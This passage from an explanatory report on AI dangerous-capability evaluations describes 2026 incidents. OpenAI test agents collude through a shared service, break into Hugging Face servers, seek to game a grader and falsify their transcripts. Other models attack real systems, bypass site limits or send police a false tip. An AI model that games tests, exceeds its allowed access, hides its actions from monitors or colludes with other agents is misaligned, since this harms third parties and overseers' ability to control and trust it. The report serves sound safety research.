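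The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February. Two new models appeared during the trial's eight weeks, so the AI group did not have the same tools throughout. A developer that has to decide on a release within weeks can't wait for a trial like this.

Persuasion results can also go out of date quickly. In May 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that chatbots had no substantial advantage over existing campaign methods. Ten months later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reported that seven newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people, published as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so a result for one company's model may not hold for another's, even in the same month.

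A trial's result also applies only to the kind of attacker it imitates. The Boston volunteers were fairly similar to the people in Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, who have basic technical training, but very different from the expert team in its higher one. The researchers made the volunteers' task easier than a real attacker's by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But the volunteers could not study at home or ask a friend for help, which made it harder.

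Researchers can learn more from each trial by recording partial progress. Only nine people finished, so researchers could learn almost nothing about small effects from the main comparison, but the 22 intermediate steps showed where people with AI got further. These steps are also closer to what an evaluator needs to predict the effect of a better model.

### Measuring the distance to harm

In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno, an intern at the think tank, proposes building evaluations around how far a particular actor is from being able to cause a particular harm. Musheno pictures a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor. The gate's height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it is. The rungs are what the actor needs, such as expertise, money, materials and access. Everyone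 starts with some rungs, and AI may add others.

AI can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply centrifuges. An ordinary person would still lack most of what is needed, while a state with a civilian nuclear industry might lack only a few things that AI could provide. Musheno makes a similar point about an experiment in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The experiment required experts, specially adapted models and a well-equipped laboratory, so it is more relevant to the danger from a skilled insider than from a novice.

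Under the proposal, evaluators would report six things:

- the harmful outcome
- the actor and what that actor already has
- the bottleneck that the model weakens
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human and physical barriers that remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders

American agencies and outside experts would develop the tests together and compare what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without the model.

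This form of threat-based design makes results easier to interpret. AISI's protocol study and the laboratory trial are consistent, because AI supplied a step near the bottom of the ladder and novices still lacked several above it. The covert chatbot had persuasive arguments but few chances to use them. Evaluators who had to list the remaining barriers would be less likely to present a good protocol or a persuasive conversation as a complete attack.

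But the distance has no obvious unit. Evaluators can count steps, days or successful people, and these measures can give different results, as they did in the laboratory trial. A single ladder also leaves out alternative routes to the same harm. And the total danger depends on how many people are at each distance. If AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% for 10,000 novices who try, it adds 90 successful attacks. Raising the chance from 40% to 60% for 100 experts adds only 20, even though each expert's chance rose by more percentage points.

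Testing all four kinds of actor with all three kinds of harm would also be very slow, since each new model would need 12 trials, and nobody can recruit a state as a participant. Evaluators could instead use quick tests of the model alone to find which capabilities it might give people, then run trials only with people who would lack few others. For biology, that probably means trained biologists working in a laboratory, who are harder to recruit than undergraduates but already have many more of the capabilities needed.

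## What incidents show about blind spots

Trials with people, like tests of a model alone, can detect only the dangers that someone thought to test for. Real incidents reveal some of the dangers they miss. Several incidents occurred in 2026, the most serious of them during a dangerous capability evaluation.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments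 meant to keep them off the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. The agents all had access to a shared service that supplied software packages, and this one left a note there asking others to upload the file. More agents found the notes and started leaving their own. By May 26, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

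On June 26, agents took administrator control of the service. A security alert went off the next day and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 4, heavy use by the agents crashed the service. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on July 7, believing it had fixed the problem. The incident leaders had not yet understood why the messages mattered.

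On July 8, agents got back onto the internet and built a new message board by a different method. Two days later, one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents used the credentials, along with flaws they had discovered in Hugging Face's software, to run their own commands on 41 of its production servers. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

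When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. On July 19, agents broke further into OpenAI's research infrastructure and set off an alert. Staff connected the two events on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21.

### What the agents were after

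OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They found roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

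Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because some of the vulnerabilities in ExploitGym cannot be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

Within hours, agents had found a way to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated grader would check their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received a perfect score.

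OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. About 60 seemed to be looking mainly for information about the grader, and about 30 mainly for solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Most agents showed some interest in both, so the disagreement is probably one of emphasis. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

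The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none of them went on to do it.

### Why this was both a blind spot and gaming

OpenAI had considered hacking ability, which ExploitGym measured. But a designer who starts from a list of skills tests how well a model hacks inside the sandbox, and one who starts from a list of attackers thinks of criminals and foreign states. Neither list would lead the designer to consider that an attack might start from the test itself, or that hundreds of agents might pool their discoveries. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

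"Blind spot" fits OpenAI's position in early May better than its position in July. By the end of May, a team at the company had seen agents trading messages and reaching the internet. After that, some people knew about the danger, but the company had not dealt with it.

The agents were also gaming the test by trying to get a passing score they had not earned, which is the opposite of a model underperforming on purpose to look safe. If they had succeeded, their ExploitGym scores would have overstated how many of the tasks they could solve. Yet the cheating was better evidence of danger than the scores would have been, since breaking into a real company's production systems is probably harder than most of the test's tasks.

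Some agents also learned to falsify their transcripts, which showed a different command from the one that ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, though all the cases it saw were small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Either way, testers can no longer rely on the transcript alone to check whether a suspicious score is genuine.

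OpenAI also found that agents given more computing power to reason were more likely to join the message board. Testers who try to bring out a model's full ability therefore need stronger containment.

### Ordinary tasks and real websites

On June 18, another OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia when it reached parts of a Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this a hack and said the model had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI did not confirm in its published account that the model had written files, and investigators were still examining that claim in September. OpenAI said the model had seen only aggregate statistics and internal file names, and neither side had evidence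 that it reached patient records.

On September 10, OpenAI notified the government agency that runs the portal. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the notification had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

In July, Anthropic also disclosed that several of its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, which partly excuses them. But Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models each worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done.

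Milder cases followed in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

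Filling in a police form takes almost no skill, so a capability test would have shown only that the model could do it. The useful question is whether the model would do it without permission, which dangerous capability evaluations of either design mostly leave to separate tests of behavior. CSIS makes the same distinction, noting that an obedient model can be dangerous in the wrong hands and a disobedient one can be harmless. The Hugging Face incident involved both high ability and disobedience.

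### A spying campaign run by people

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in cyberattacks on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers had deceived the model about the purpose of the work. The model made mistakes, such as claiming to have found login details that did not work.

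This case fits threat-based design much better than the others do. A human attacker pursued a familiar goal through a familiar sequence of steps, and the model mainly reduced the labor involved. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed measuring that kind of saving eight months earlier.

### What testers and frameworks had covered

| Event | Had testers measured the ability? | Did a published framework describe the scenario? |
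|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | Yes | Yes, in general terms, though Anthropic's own policy listed cyber operations only as under assessment |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Hacking, yes | Not closely |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hacking, yes; cooperation among hundreds of agents, apparently not | Only as part of broad concerns about loss of control |
| Claude on real websites, reported October 2026 | Mostly basic skills that earlier tests covered | No, and the harm was far below the level that frameworks address |

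Developers had measured the main technical skill in nearly every case, so capability-based design covered the relevant skills fairly well. But knowing that a model could hack did not let developers predict when it would do so. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model acting by itself, but a threshold leads to stronger protection only after testing, and the harm at Hugging Face happened during the tests.

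Some scenario lists came close to describing what happened. In February 2026, according to SOFX, Anthropic listed eight ways a model might commit catastrophic sabotage, including unauthorized copies of a model running inside a company and sabotage at competing AI developers. OpenAI's agents operated without permission and attacked another AI company, but they were trying to pass a test. An earlier sabotage report from Anthropic (2025) had explicitly excluded "test-hardcoding", in which a model writes code to pass a particular test without solving the underlying problem. It was reasonable in 2025 to treat that as a separate and smaller problem, but a year later a similar attempt to pass a test without solving it led to the most serious of the listed incidents.

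### Would better scenarios have helped?

By the end of May, OpenAI had seen nearly everything it needed to write the right scenario, in which agents with impossible tasks share notes, reach the internet and look for help on other companies' systems. If its staff had taken this scenario seriously, they could have removed the unsolvable tasks or stopped the agents from sharing a service. ExploitGym had already warned that some tasks might be impossible.

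Companies now turn incidents into tests. Anthropic studies individual cases of misbehavior to connect abstract threat models with failures that testers can measure. OpenAI has written an evaluation of how often models attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that customers use. That may still not be enough when agents share what they find, because a hundredfold drop from 700 agents would leave seven, and only one agent was needed to find the credentials.

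The right scenario is also much easier to write after an incident than before it. It would have been hard to predict that agents would attack a company to learn about a grader that did not exist, or that a model would invent a tip for the police. Testers who add a scenario after each incident may end up preparing for a repeat of that incident, as the Pentagon planners prepared for a repeat of the Gulf War.

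The alternative is to watch what models do, without predicting why they do it. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

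But an alert did go off on June 27, and staff let the run continue. They knew that agents were using the service as a message board but did not see what this could lead to. A scenario might have helped them understand the warning. Monitors also depend on someone's list of bad behavior. Anthropic's classifier looks for escapes and unexpected internet access, so it might miss a false tip that a model sends through a browser it has permission to use.

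Monitoring by people with the authority to stop a run seems more likely to have prevented the Hugging Face break-in than another pre-release test of either design. Monitoring also caught the spying campaign, though only after the group had got into some of its targets. OpenAI has changed its rule for alerts accordingly, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June 27 run.

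### Limits of the evidence

Outsiders mostly know about these incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic looked for them and published what they found. A company that did neither would appear safer. OpenAI set which dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR did not examine whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. It acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

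METR also had far too much material to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze most of the transcripts. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in them. Its account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than the basic facts of the attack, which OpenAI and Hugging Face also investigated.

Hindsight affects the claims about prevention. OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and a monitor built after an incident will usually catch that incident. A better test would measure how the monitor performs on misbehavior its designers have not seen and how many false alarms it raises.

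Nobody knows how many near misses there have been. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models reached the open internet and attacked real targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That rate, about one in 120 million, is a poor estimate of the risk because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anything real. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in under 0.01% of its responses, which could still mean nearly 10,000 cases in 100 million responses.

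METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. These logs would help evaluators see how common each problem is. The Hugging Face break-in may have come close to being worse, because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on July 12, and METR could not find out why.

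Known incidents are also a biased sample of dangers. A computer attack can take hours and leave detailed logs, while someone using AI to develop a biological weapon might work for years in a laboratory that no AI company can see. The lack of a known biological incident is therefore only weak evidence that the tests for biological weapons are good enough.
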